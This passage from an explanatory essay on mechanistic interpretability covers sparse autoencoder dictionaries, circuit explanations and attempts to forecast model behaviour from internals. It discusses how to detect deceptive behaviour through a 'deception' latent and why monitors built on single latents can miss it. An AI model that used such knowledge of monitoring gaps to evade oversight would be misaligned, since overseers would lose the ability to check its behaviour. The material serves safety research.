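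Eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the latents were never active over a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million latents in use.

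One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers fixed this latent at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. Another latent responded to many kinds of error in computer code. Turning it up made the model report an error in correct code, and setting it to a strongly negative value made the model give the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. When the researchers turned up a latent for addition, the model gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplied 1 by 2. They had labelled the latents based only on when they were active, so the steering results were an independent test of the labels.

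Templeton and colleagues also said that their dictionaries were incomplete, and that they had no rigorous way to check whether the latents matched the model's own computation. The model could name every London borough, but they found latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often the concept appeared in text. They estimated that a dictionary would need around a billion active latents to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The model may still represent such a concept by combining others.

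### The hope of a complete list

If researchers had a complete list of a model's features, they could check that none represents deception, for example, and conclude that the model never deceives the user. Researchers call this hope enumerative safety. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, quote Elhage and colleagues' aim to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model" and Olah's example of verifying that a model will never lie.

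The argument requires a correctly labelled latent for every relevant feature, and each latent must be active whenever its feature is present. The forbidden behaviour must also have a feature of its own rather than arise from a combination of harmless ones. A dictionary can be very useful without meeting these conditions, but a claim that the network will never do something can be false because of a single missing latent.

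### What the reconstruction leaves out

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% was outside them. Larger dictionaries leave out less, but perhaps never nothing. For one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve, which Shi and colleagues report, for the unexplained share with N latents:

0.186 + 2.708 N^(−0.317).

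This gives 31% for 16,000 latents, 22% for a million and an extrapolated 18.6% for an unlimited number. Larger dictionaries also tend to do badly in the same contexts as smaller ones, so the omissions are systematic.

A component's share of the variance is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. In an experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) split a model's vectors for various concepts into two parts, one of which typically held only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping this small part for another concept's brought the other concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the large remainder. The experiment didn't test whether SAEs miss the small part, but an error of 20% is large enough to include something important. Conversely, Braun and colleagues (2024) found an SAE that devoted 593 latents to the area around a single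 direction that had almost no effect on the output after the first token.

Good reconstruction doesn't show that the latents are the right ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. They gave each sparse autoencoder the correct number of latents and level of sparsity. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, a widely used design, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. Twenty wrong directions can add up to nearly the right vector when there are so many directions in so few dimensions. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features in the same test, so the task was possible.

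When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. This is a serious problem for enumerative safety, because the features that a safety team most wants to find may be rare. But the artificial features were unrelated to one another, so we can't apply these percentages directly to a language model.

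### One feature, many latents

The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. This is called feature splitting. It could mean that a larger dictionary shows finer distinctions that the model makes, but the training loss can favour splitting even when there are no such distinctions. Makelov and colleagues, as summarised by Shi and colleagues, considered data with only two underlying features, each a round cloud of points in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two.

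Splitting also affects curved features. Bhalla and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B spread each curved feature over far more latents than the feature has dimensions, with each latent covering a small region of it. A latent's label can therefore be correct but give no idea of the whole feature.

A complete list would be more plausible if larger dictionaries converged on a set of basic units. Leask (2025) tested this in two ways in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. First, Leask moved latents from a large dictionary into a smaller one trained on the same activations. Some only replaced latents that the small dictionary already had. Others added something new and together cut its squared error by about 10%, so the small dictionary had been incomplete.

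The second test trained another SAE on the directions of 49,152 latents from a GPT-2 dictionary. With only 2,304 latents, about four active at a time, it explained 55% of the variance in those directions. Many latents in the large dictionary are therefore at least partly combinations of simpler ones. The test examined only the directions, and it doesn't show whether the model uses the large dictionary's latents or the simpler ones. Leask suggests choosing the dictionary size that suits the task, which is sensible for most work but abandons the goal of a definitive list.

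### Latents that are silent when they should be active

Sparsity can also make a latent miss cases of the feature it appears to detect. Suppose w₁ is the direction for "starts with S" and w₂ is the direction for the word "short", where w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. On the word "short", the activation vector is w₁ + w₂. A dictionary with latents for w₁ and w₂ must activate both, which incurs a penalty of 2λ.

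Now suppose that the second latent's direction is w₁ + w₂ and the first latent's encoder is w₁ − w₂. On "short", the first latent's activation is 1 − 1 = 0, and the second reconstructs the whole vector by itself, with a penalty of √2λ, or about 1.41λ. Nothing changes for other words that start with S. The reconstruction is still perfect and the penalty is lower, so training favours a "starts with S" latent that ignores "short". This is called feature absorption, and it doesn't require superposition, since w₁ and w₂ are at right angles.

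Chanin and colleagues found this case in Gemma 2 2B, as Shi and colleagues report. One latent detected words beginning with S fairly well but did not activate on "short", where a latent specific to that word activated instead. Removing the "short" latent lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Across many dictionaries, the average absorption rate reached about 35%, and it rose with dictionary size and sparsity. These tests covered only first letters, and the rates depend on thresholds the researchers chose by hand.

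If the same thing happens with more important concepts, a latent for fraud could activate on every common kind of fraud but fail to activate on fraud involving invoices, because a latent labelled "invoices" represents both the invoices and the fraud. The fraud latent's top examples would all look correct, so they wouldn't reveal the gap.

### Different dictionaries from the same activations

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. For each pair of SAEs, they matched each latent in one with a latent in the other so that the matches were as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. For Pythia 160M, a small model, 42% of about 33,000 latents were shared. For Llama 3 8B, 30% of 131,000 were.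 Even among nine SAEs for the small model, about 35% of the latents in one had no counterpart in any of the others.

Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other SAE responded to something unrelated. A single run therefore seems to miss features that another run would find. SAEs with the ReLU and penalty described above agreed more than TopK SAEs did. Leask found a close counterpart for 94% of the 3,072 latents in a small dictionary.

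Two different dictionaries could still hold the same information. One person might describe places on a map by how far north and east they are, and another by their distance along and across a diagonal road. Both descriptions are complete. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence that something similar happens in SAEs. Latents that reappear from run to run carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The other latents individually have little effect and respond mostly to rare surface patterns in the text, but they lie in low-dimensional spaces that do reappear.

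This makes the disagreement between runs less of a problem for studying a model's usual behaviour than for enumerative safety, which requires a readable label for every feature, including rare ones.

### Good labels for random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, and compared them with SAEs for trained Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens in a passage activated the latent. Its scores were often similar for random and trained networks, especially the larger ones. The scores fell to about chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

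Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may score well on random networks because text is already sparse. If the input to a layer is a sum of a few word directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of a few new directions, which an SAE can find. A description such as "the word 'however'" then scores very well. In the random networks, latents did tend to respond to one token or a few, while in trained networks they became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score doesn't prove that SAEs find anything more in trained models, but they don't rule out that SAEs do.

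Random and trained networks are easier to tell apart when researchers know what the network should represent. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues (2024) that used latents to reconstruct the chess board. The score was 0.85 for a model trained on chess moves and 0.01 for a random one. However, simple classifiers trained on the activations scored 0.98, so the dictionary missed some of what the model represents.

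Korznikov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a trained language model, but fixed part of each SAE at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for the quality of their descriptions, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's output. The results count more against the usual scores than against SAEs, because the rest of each SAE was still trained and, as Shi and colleagues point out, random directions did much worse in another experiment, on controlling a known circuit.

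### Comparisons with simpler methods

If latents capture the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) with probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations to detect a named property. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For the SAE probes, they chose up to 128 latents whose activations differed most between the two classes and fitted a classifier to them. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied directly to the activations.

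One study tested whether adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to the standard methods, then choosing whichever method did best on validation data, improved performance. With plenty of data, an SAE probe was chosen in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also gave no meaningful gain when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong, although the researchers had expected interpretable latents to help in these conditions.

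Distribution shift matters most for prediction. In eight tasks, the researchers changed the test inputs, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The SAE probes often did worse on these inputs than ordinary logistic regression. A probe for the phrase "living room" used one latent for mentions of living rooms and another for materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent slightly improved its performance on the changed inputs. The labels helped identify a bad cue but didn't make the probe reliable.

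In 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind also reported disappointing results on practical tasks. That year, Wu and colleagues compared methods of steering a model towards 500 concepts, scoring the outputs from 0 to 2 on how well they expressed the concept, followed instructions and read fluently. According to Shi and colleagues, asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, adding the average difference between activations with and without the concept scored 0.239, and using SAE latents scored 0.165.

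### What dictionaries may still be good for

Part of the poor steering result came from choosing the wrong latents. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to choose and label the latents, SAE steering came close to a standard fine-tuning method, though it remained below prompting. Better designs have also reduced some failures. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first few latents must reconstruct the activations on their own, then a larger group that includes them must do the same, and so on. A general latent therefore can't leave gaps for specific ones to fill, which reduces the absorption of first-letter features. But Matryoshka was also one of the three designs that recovered only 7–9% of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

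Some of the tests are unreliable. Chanin (2026) checked a popular set of SAE benchmarks against artificial data with known features. On one benchmark, a dictionary made of true features with exactly correct activations ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. A low or high score may therefore reflect a bad test.

Probes can only look for concepts somebody has already named, while a dictionary can suggest new ones. An experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), described by Shi and colleagues, shows how this could help. They trained a classifier to recognise people's professions on data in which gender always matched profession, so the classifier relied on gender. A person then read the labels of the 67 latents that mattered most in a small model and switched off 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the group the classifier did worst on rose from 24% to 76%. Switching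 off 55 random latents made no difference.

A probe for gender would have needed examples that separated gender from profession, but nobody had to supply them here. The person did know the task and could recognise gender as a bad cue, so this only partly tests whether dictionaries can help people discover something unexpected. Kantamneni and colleagues tried using dictionaries to find errors in datasets, a related task, and got similar results with simpler methods. Discovering unknown concepts is the most promising use for dictionaries, but nobody has yet measured well how much they help.

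### What a label allows us to expect

If a latent with a well-tested label is strongly active on ordinary text, the concept is probably present. Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate about 1,000 activations for each of four latents. Strong activations nearly always fitted the label and weak ones fitted less well, though the researchers had picked latents with simple meanings. They found it harder to measure how reliably a latent becomes active when its concept is present. Absorption is one reason it may stay inactive. A monitor based on a single latent can therefore give good warnings, but the absence of a warning is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

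Labels are a poorer guide to what a latent does when someone turns it up. Shi and colleagues describe a May 2026 experiment with ten groups of similar-looking latents, in which a language model had to guess which latent in each group would steer a given prompt. Using the passages that most activated each latent, the model scored 0.457, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Adding information about which later latents each one affects improved the score to 0.381. The groups were deliberately difficult, but the results show that two latents can fit nearly the same label and do different things.

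Even a correct label describes only what a latent responds to, not what the model will do. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A latent for deception may be active while a model summarises a spy novel or warns a user about a scam. To predict from its activity that the model is about to deceive someone, we would need to know which later parts of the network it affects, and under what conditions.

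## From a named mechanism to a predicted behaviour

To explain how a neuron or latent affects what the model does, researchers usually look for the circuit it belongs to. Some circuits have helped researchers predict behaviour on new inputs, but a circuit that correctly explains the cases they studied can still predict others poorly.

### What a circuit claim asserts

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides a circuit claim into an algorithm and the places in the network where its steps happen. For example, someone might claim that a model answers questions like "Does this item cost between 5 and 10 dollars?" by checking whether the price is above the lower limit, checking whether it is below the upper limit, and answering yes if both are true. They would also specify which activations hold the result of each check.

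Ablation tests whether those activations matter. Removing the ones for "below the upper limit" should disrupt the answers that depend on the upper limit and leave the others unchanged. Patching is a more demanding test, in which researchers save an activation from a run on one input and insert it into a run on another. For example, if the range is 5 to 10, the model should answer no for prices of 12 and 3, because 12 is too high and 3 is too low. If we copy the activations for "below the upper limit" from the run with 3 into the run with 12, both intermediate values are true, so the model should answer yes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

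In the verb-agreement experiment on Llama, a circuit was faithful if it reproduced the behaviour on its own, and complete if the rest of the network could no longer do the task without it. If a network contains two copies of a calculation and either is enough for the right answer, one copy alone is faithful but not complete. The two copies together pass both tests, but this result covers only the inputs tested. On other inputs, one copy might break down and contradict the other. Researchers therefore have to measure a circuit's predictive value separately, on inputs that played no part in finding the circuit.

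Intervention results also need careful interpretation. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that after researchers ablate an attention head, later parts of the network can partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. A large effect can also mislead. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one song region disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover. The results differ because the sudden silencing also disturbs other circuits. Hu and colleagues recommend specifying exactly what operation a part performs, then deriving which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should not. The swap between 12 and 3 is a good test because few other accounts would predict a yes from two runs that each gave a no.

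### Adding on a circle

The most thoroughly explained circuits are in small networks that learn modular addition, which is addition that wraps around, as on a clock where 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these, and it got nearly all the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy grokking.

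The trained network turns addition into rotation. It represents each number a as a point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles. The attention and MLP layers do this with the identity

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

and the corresponding one for the sine. The last matrices give each candidate answer c the score

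cos w(a + b − c),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

With only one frequency, the correct answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. The network instead adds the scores for five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, because no wrong answer is close to the maximum at all five frequencies.

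Nanda and colleagues found this structure in both the weights and the activations. The matrix that maps the neurons to the output scores consists almost entirely of waves at the five frequencies, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of its size. A weighted sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the scores across all pairs and all candidate answers. Removing the five frequencies reduces performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improves it.

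When the researchers used their formula in place of the network's own scores, the loss on the test pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The 5% of the variance that the formula leaves out was therefore harmful on balance. This is good evidence that they found the mechanism behind the correct answers, but predicting the network's rare mistakes would also require studying the remaining 5%.

The formula explains why the network is right about pairs it never saw in training, and it predicts what happens when somebody removes a frequency. It also makes it possible to measure progress that doesn't show up in the test accuracy. With only the five frequencies kept, the loss was already improving while the intact network still got most unseen pairs wrong. This measurement relied partly on hindsight, since the researchers had identified the five frequencies in the finished network. Nobody needs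 the formula to find out the network's answers, because running all 12,769 pairs takes very little computation.

### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks do the same sums differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. A standard transformer used the algorithm described above, which they call the clock. It requires multiplying values that depend on the two inputs, which attention can do. A transformer with constant attention weights instead used an algorithm they call the pizza, which starts by averaging the two points on the circle:

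½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The line from the centre through this average depends only on the sum, so the network can work out the answer from it. But the average is closer to the centre the further apart a and b are on the circle, and the score for c becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c).

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the inputs. On an ordinary clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs average to the centre, so a pizza network with a single circle could not tell their sums, 8 and 10, apart. No two of 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor is only 0.027 for the pairs nearest to opposite, compared with 1 when a and b are equal.

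Both networks learn to add, so a test of their answers would not reveal this difference. Zhong and colleagues exposed it by reducing the representations of the numbers to a single circle. The pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for certain values of a − b, as the formula predicts. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. With three circles, the pizza network reached 91.4% and the clock network 100%. A pizza network needs several circles because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

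On single circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the pizza network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. Someone who knew only the clock formula might have accepted 75% as a fair description of a messy network, and would then have been wrong about which pairs fail when the network loses a circle.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that one abstract algorithm covers modular addition across networks. Earlier studies it reviews had found networks with three to eight frequencies, and different circuits when the training settings changed. Hu and colleagues also expect some explanations to hold at an abstract level while the parts that implement them vary. Such an explanation would apply to more networks but predict less about each one. If it covers both the clock and the pizza, we can't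 use it to predict whether a damaged network will fail on nearly opposite pairs.

### Many explanations that pass the same tests

A single network can also have several explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each had about 536 consistent ways of labelling its neurons with logical operations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

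Two explanations of how a network computes XOR can conflict while agreeing on every answer. One algorithm computes "a or b" and "a and b", and returns true if the first holds and the second does not. Another computes "a but not b" and "b but not a", and returns true if either holds. When both inputs are true, both intermediate values are true in the first algorithm and false in the second. Patching does not always show which algorithm the network uses. When Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match them to the network's activations that passed every swap, including some for each algorithm.

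As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, at least up to four operations. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

These counts probably overstate the problem for someone who only wants predictions. Many of the circuits may differ in ways that never affect an answer. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from a little random noise, so explanations that pass the tests must predict the same output for every input the network will normally receive. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that one could accept several explanations if all of them predict well.

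With a language model, however, tests leave out nearly all possible inputs, and explanations that pass the tests can conflict on the untested ones, like the two labels for the translation neuron that might detect doctors or men. To choose between rival explanations, researchers would have to find inputs for which they predict different answers and run the model on those. Méloux and colleagues have not shown that large models have as many rival explanations as their small networks, and whether the problem disappears with size is still an open question.

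### Tracing a single prompt

The best-known method for tracing how a language model arrived at a single token is the attribution graph, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025. They build a replacement model by swapping the MLP layers for transcoders, so that the parts doing the computation have readable labels. The transcoders don't reproduce the layers exactly, so the researchers add an error term at each layer and position to make up the difference on the prompt being studied. They also fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from the original run.

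The replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Direct effects between features are also simple to calculate from the virtual weights. The graph shows the largest effects, leading from the words of the prompt to the next token. The graph also includes the error terms, but they have no labels, so a graph in which they have large effects explains little.

In one published example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and wrote a rhyming second line that ended in "rabbit". The graph contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. This suggested that the model had chosen a rhyme in advance. To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature in the original model, which then wrote a line ending in "habit". They reported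 that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Even a perfect graph describes only one prompt. In the earlier network that computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), an input of 3 activates the neuron with the positive input weight and leaves the other inactive. If we hold the neurons in these states and trace the output, we find that it equals the input, with no error. For an input of −3, this explanation predicts −3, but the network returns 3. The inactive neuron contributed nothing to the first trace, so we can't tell from that trace when it will become active.

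Attribution graphs have the same limitation, because a feature that is inactive on one prompt can be decisive on the next. Fixing the attention weights adds a second limitation, since the graph can't show why a head attended to one word rather than another, and the head may attend to a different word on another prompt. To turn the rabbit example into a rule about rhymes, we would need to know in which poems the model still chooses the rhyme before writing the line. That requires testing many poems, and we can use the graph to decide what to look for in them.

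### Forecasting a rule from attention

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network's internal workings on familiar inputs could predict its behaviour on unfamiliar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as true or false. The true strings in the training data were properly nested, such as "(())", and the false ones had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore classify every training string correctly either by counting the brackets or by checking the nesting.

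The string "())(" passes the counting rule because it has two brackets of each kind, but it fails the nesting rule because the second closing bracket has no partner before it. All the networks classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, yet they disagreed widely about 1,000 strings like this one. Some followed the counting rule and others mostly followed the nesting rule. Eighteen of the one-layer networks followed neither rule and instead checked whether the string began with an opening bracket. They did not use this shortcut on familiar strings, where it would have given many wrong answers.

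To predict which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues looked at how its attention heads treated familiar strings. As you read a properly nested string from the start, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. Some heads attended differently to the positions where a string broke this condition, and the researchers expected networks with such heads to follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the rule on most of the unfamiliar strings. About a third of the networks that followed the rule had no such head, so the prediction missed them.

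The researchers also compared the heads with a simpler predictor that used only each network's depth, width and weight decay (a training setting that keeps weights small). Given one network that followed the nesting rule and one that did not, they measured how often each predictor ranked the first higher, so chance is 0.5. On networks held out at random, the simpler predictor scored 0.95 and the heads 0.85. But when the held-out networks had a combination of depth and weight decay that was absent from the other networks, the simpler predictor scored 0.54 and the heads 0.73. Looking inside the networks was therefore most useful when there was no record of how similar networks had behaved.

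A second experiment used 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. The models differed essentially only in their random starting points and the order of their training data. "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" should become "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", which requires moving the main verb's auxiliary, "does", to the front. A model that moves the first auxiliary would start the question with "Doesn't". As with the brackets, both rules gave the right answer on all the training data. A head that attended to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences predicted the model's rule with a score of 0.76.

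Li and colleagues then tested whether the bracket heads produce the nesting rule, by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. Some heads, which they call violation-detecting, consistently attend more to the positions that break the nesting condition. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule less after this ablation, as expected. Other heads, called sign-matching, attend to those positions only if the string also ends in violation of the condition. Networks with these heads followed the rule more after the ablation. The presence of sign-matching heads therefore predicted that a network would follow the rule, even though the heads worked against it.

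The researchers suggest that the sign-matching heads are side effects of learning the nesting rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings. Ablating the heads on familiar strings would not have revealed their effect on unfamiliar ones, because it lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average and the two effects were only weakly correlated. In the question models, ablating the predictive heads changed the results on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average. Li and colleagues therefore present the reversal in the bracket networks as proof that it can happen, and do not claim that it is common.

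This is one of the clearest cases of researchers using a network's internals to predict its behaviour on new inputs. However, they could check that the heads were a reliable sign only because they had hundreds of similar networks to run on the unfamiliar strings. A company with one very large model has no comparable set of networks. The tasks also had two obvious candidate rules, so the researchers knew what to look for.

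### Predicting when an answer is wrong

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked the narrower question of whether a full-sized language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, gives the correct answer. One of their five tasks was the price question from the start of this section. They took algorithms that earlier studies had proposed for the tasks and searched the residual stream for directions that hold the algorithms' intermediate values. The search selects directions along which swapping activations between inputs produces the answers the algorithms predict.

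Their best method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model is using the same algorithm on a new question. Suppose the model answers a price question written in an unfamiliar format. The researchers take the intermediate value from that run, insert it into several runs on questions the model answered correctly, and see whether the answers change as the algorithm predicts. If they do, the model probably computed the value in its usual way, so its answer is probably right. Otherwise, the model probably produced its answer some other way.

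For comparison, the researchers used both the model's own confidence and classifiers trained to recognise correct answers from its activations. The scores below show how often each method ranked a correct answer above a wrong one in the price task. The unfamiliar questions used a lira sign instead of the dollar sign.

| Method | Familiar questions | Changed currency |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the first tokens of the answer | 0.793 | 0.631 |
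| Classifier on the last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Classifier on the intermediate values | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

On familiar questions, the classifiers did better than counterfactual simulation. After the change of currency, they lost most of their advantage over chance, even though the model still answered 91% of the questions correctly, down from 96%. The classifier on the intermediate values did badly even though it had access to the right part of the network. It did help to test whether those values had their usual effect.

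Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes that Huang and colleagues tried. It did less well when they knew little about the mechanism. For a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, they could use only the shared format of the questions. On familiar questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785 and the model's confidence in its answer scored 0.810. On an instruction-following task with longer prompts, counterfactual simulation scored 0.860 and confidence scored 0.931.

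The method also requires running the model on each new question and then several more times. It can flag an answer as probably wrong, but it can't be used to predict how often the model will fail on a kind of question that nobody has tried. Li and colleagues came closer to such a forecast, because their predictions used only the networks' behaviour on familiar strings.

Huang and colleagues found that directions which passed more swap tests generally predicted correctness better, except among those that passed nearly all of them. Some directions in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted correctness poorly on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers think the model computes these values easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. In the price task, for example, a model might always register the limits correctly but sometimes fail to compare the price with them. The activations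 for the limits would then be an essential part of the mechanism but would not help us predict when it fails.

These methods still fall far short on harder tasks. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a competition in which participants receive an olympiad mathematics problem and a model that solves it, and use the model's internals to help predict whether it would still solve altered versions of the problem. In early trials on a model with 8 billion parameters, a classifier trained on activations was right 58% of the time, and one based on the model's confidence during its reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The first figure had a margin of 7.5 percentage points, so it is barely distinguishable from chance. Nobody has found the mechanism by which the model solves these problems, so neither method uses one.

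### What connects a mechanism to a forecast

The sign-matching heads predicted a rule that they did not help to carry out, so a successful forecast does not show that somebody has found the mechanism. The early directions in Llama helped to produce answers without predicting whether they were right, so evidence for a mechanism is not automatically evidence for a forecast.

A mechanism can predict behaviour on new inputs only if it also produces the behaviour on those inputs and its state differs between the cases we want to tell apart. The pizza formula meets both conditions because it applies to every pair of numbers and its extra factor identifies the pairs that a damaged network will get wrong. Counterfactual simulation checks the first condition separately for each input, which explains why it held up better when the currency changed than classifiers that had only learned what correct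 answers usually look like.

A sign that plays no part in the mechanism can still predict the behaviour well, because training tends to produce the sign and the behaviour together. This works only if the new network learned in much the same way as the ones already studied, and it could fail if further training changes the behaviour but leaves the sign in place. Researchers could avoid that failure by forecasting from the mechanism and checking that it is still at work, but they would need to know which parts to check and what else in the network could override them.

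## Too many parts, combinations and situations

Checking that a mechanism still governs the behaviour is hard in a large model because the model has too many parts for people to study, the parts can combine in too many ways, and users can put the model in too many situations. Progress on one of these problems may not help with the other two.

### The number of parts

If a person needed ten minutes to study each of the 34 million latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, the work would take about 2,800 working years. If an AI system needed ten seconds per latent, 1,000 copies running in parallel would finish in about four days. These speeds are only illustrative, but labelling suits automation well because a program can label each part separately, so twice as many parts take only twice as much work.

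*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into splitting a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. Automated labelling mainly speeds up the describing. It can't make up for a poor split, and it leaves a great deal to test. If 5% of 34 million labels were wrong, that would be 1.7 million errors, and nobody would know which labels they were in.

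### Combinations of parts

A dictionary of 34 million latents contains about 5.8 × 10¹⁴ pairs and 6.6 × 10²¹ triples. At a million tests per second, testing every pair would take 18 years and testing every triple about 200 million years.

Most of these combinations never matter. Fewer than 300 latents are active on a typical token, which leaves at most about 45,000 pairs per token. But someone forecasting behaviour has to allow for pairs that have not yet occurred. If two features are each active on one token in 100,000, independently of each other, they are active together on one token in ten billion. A sample of ten million tokens would almost certainly not include the pair, but it would occur about 100 times in a widely used model that processes a trillion tokens.

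Small errors in the descriptions can also add up. Suppose we replace each of 100 layers with a simplified version whose output is off by 1%. If the outputs are too high as often as too low, the errors mostly cancel, and the final result is typically off by about 10%. If every output is 1% too high, the final result is about 170% too high. We can't tell which case applies from descriptions of the separate layers, because that depends on how the errors are related.

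### Situations

The third problem, the number of possible situations, would remain even if we understood every part and every combination. An agent is a model that acts by using tools, such as a program that runs code, and then reads the results, so its actions change its next input. For example, an agent told to free up disk space might delete a folder and then receive an error message from a program that needed that folder. To predict the agent's fiftieth action, we would have to predict how the first 49 would change the computer.

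An agent that can choose among ten actions at each step has 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 steps. If a forecast is right about each step 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of being right about 1,000 steps in a row. But many sequences lead to the same result, so it can be easier to forecast whether the agent will finish the job than which steps it will take.

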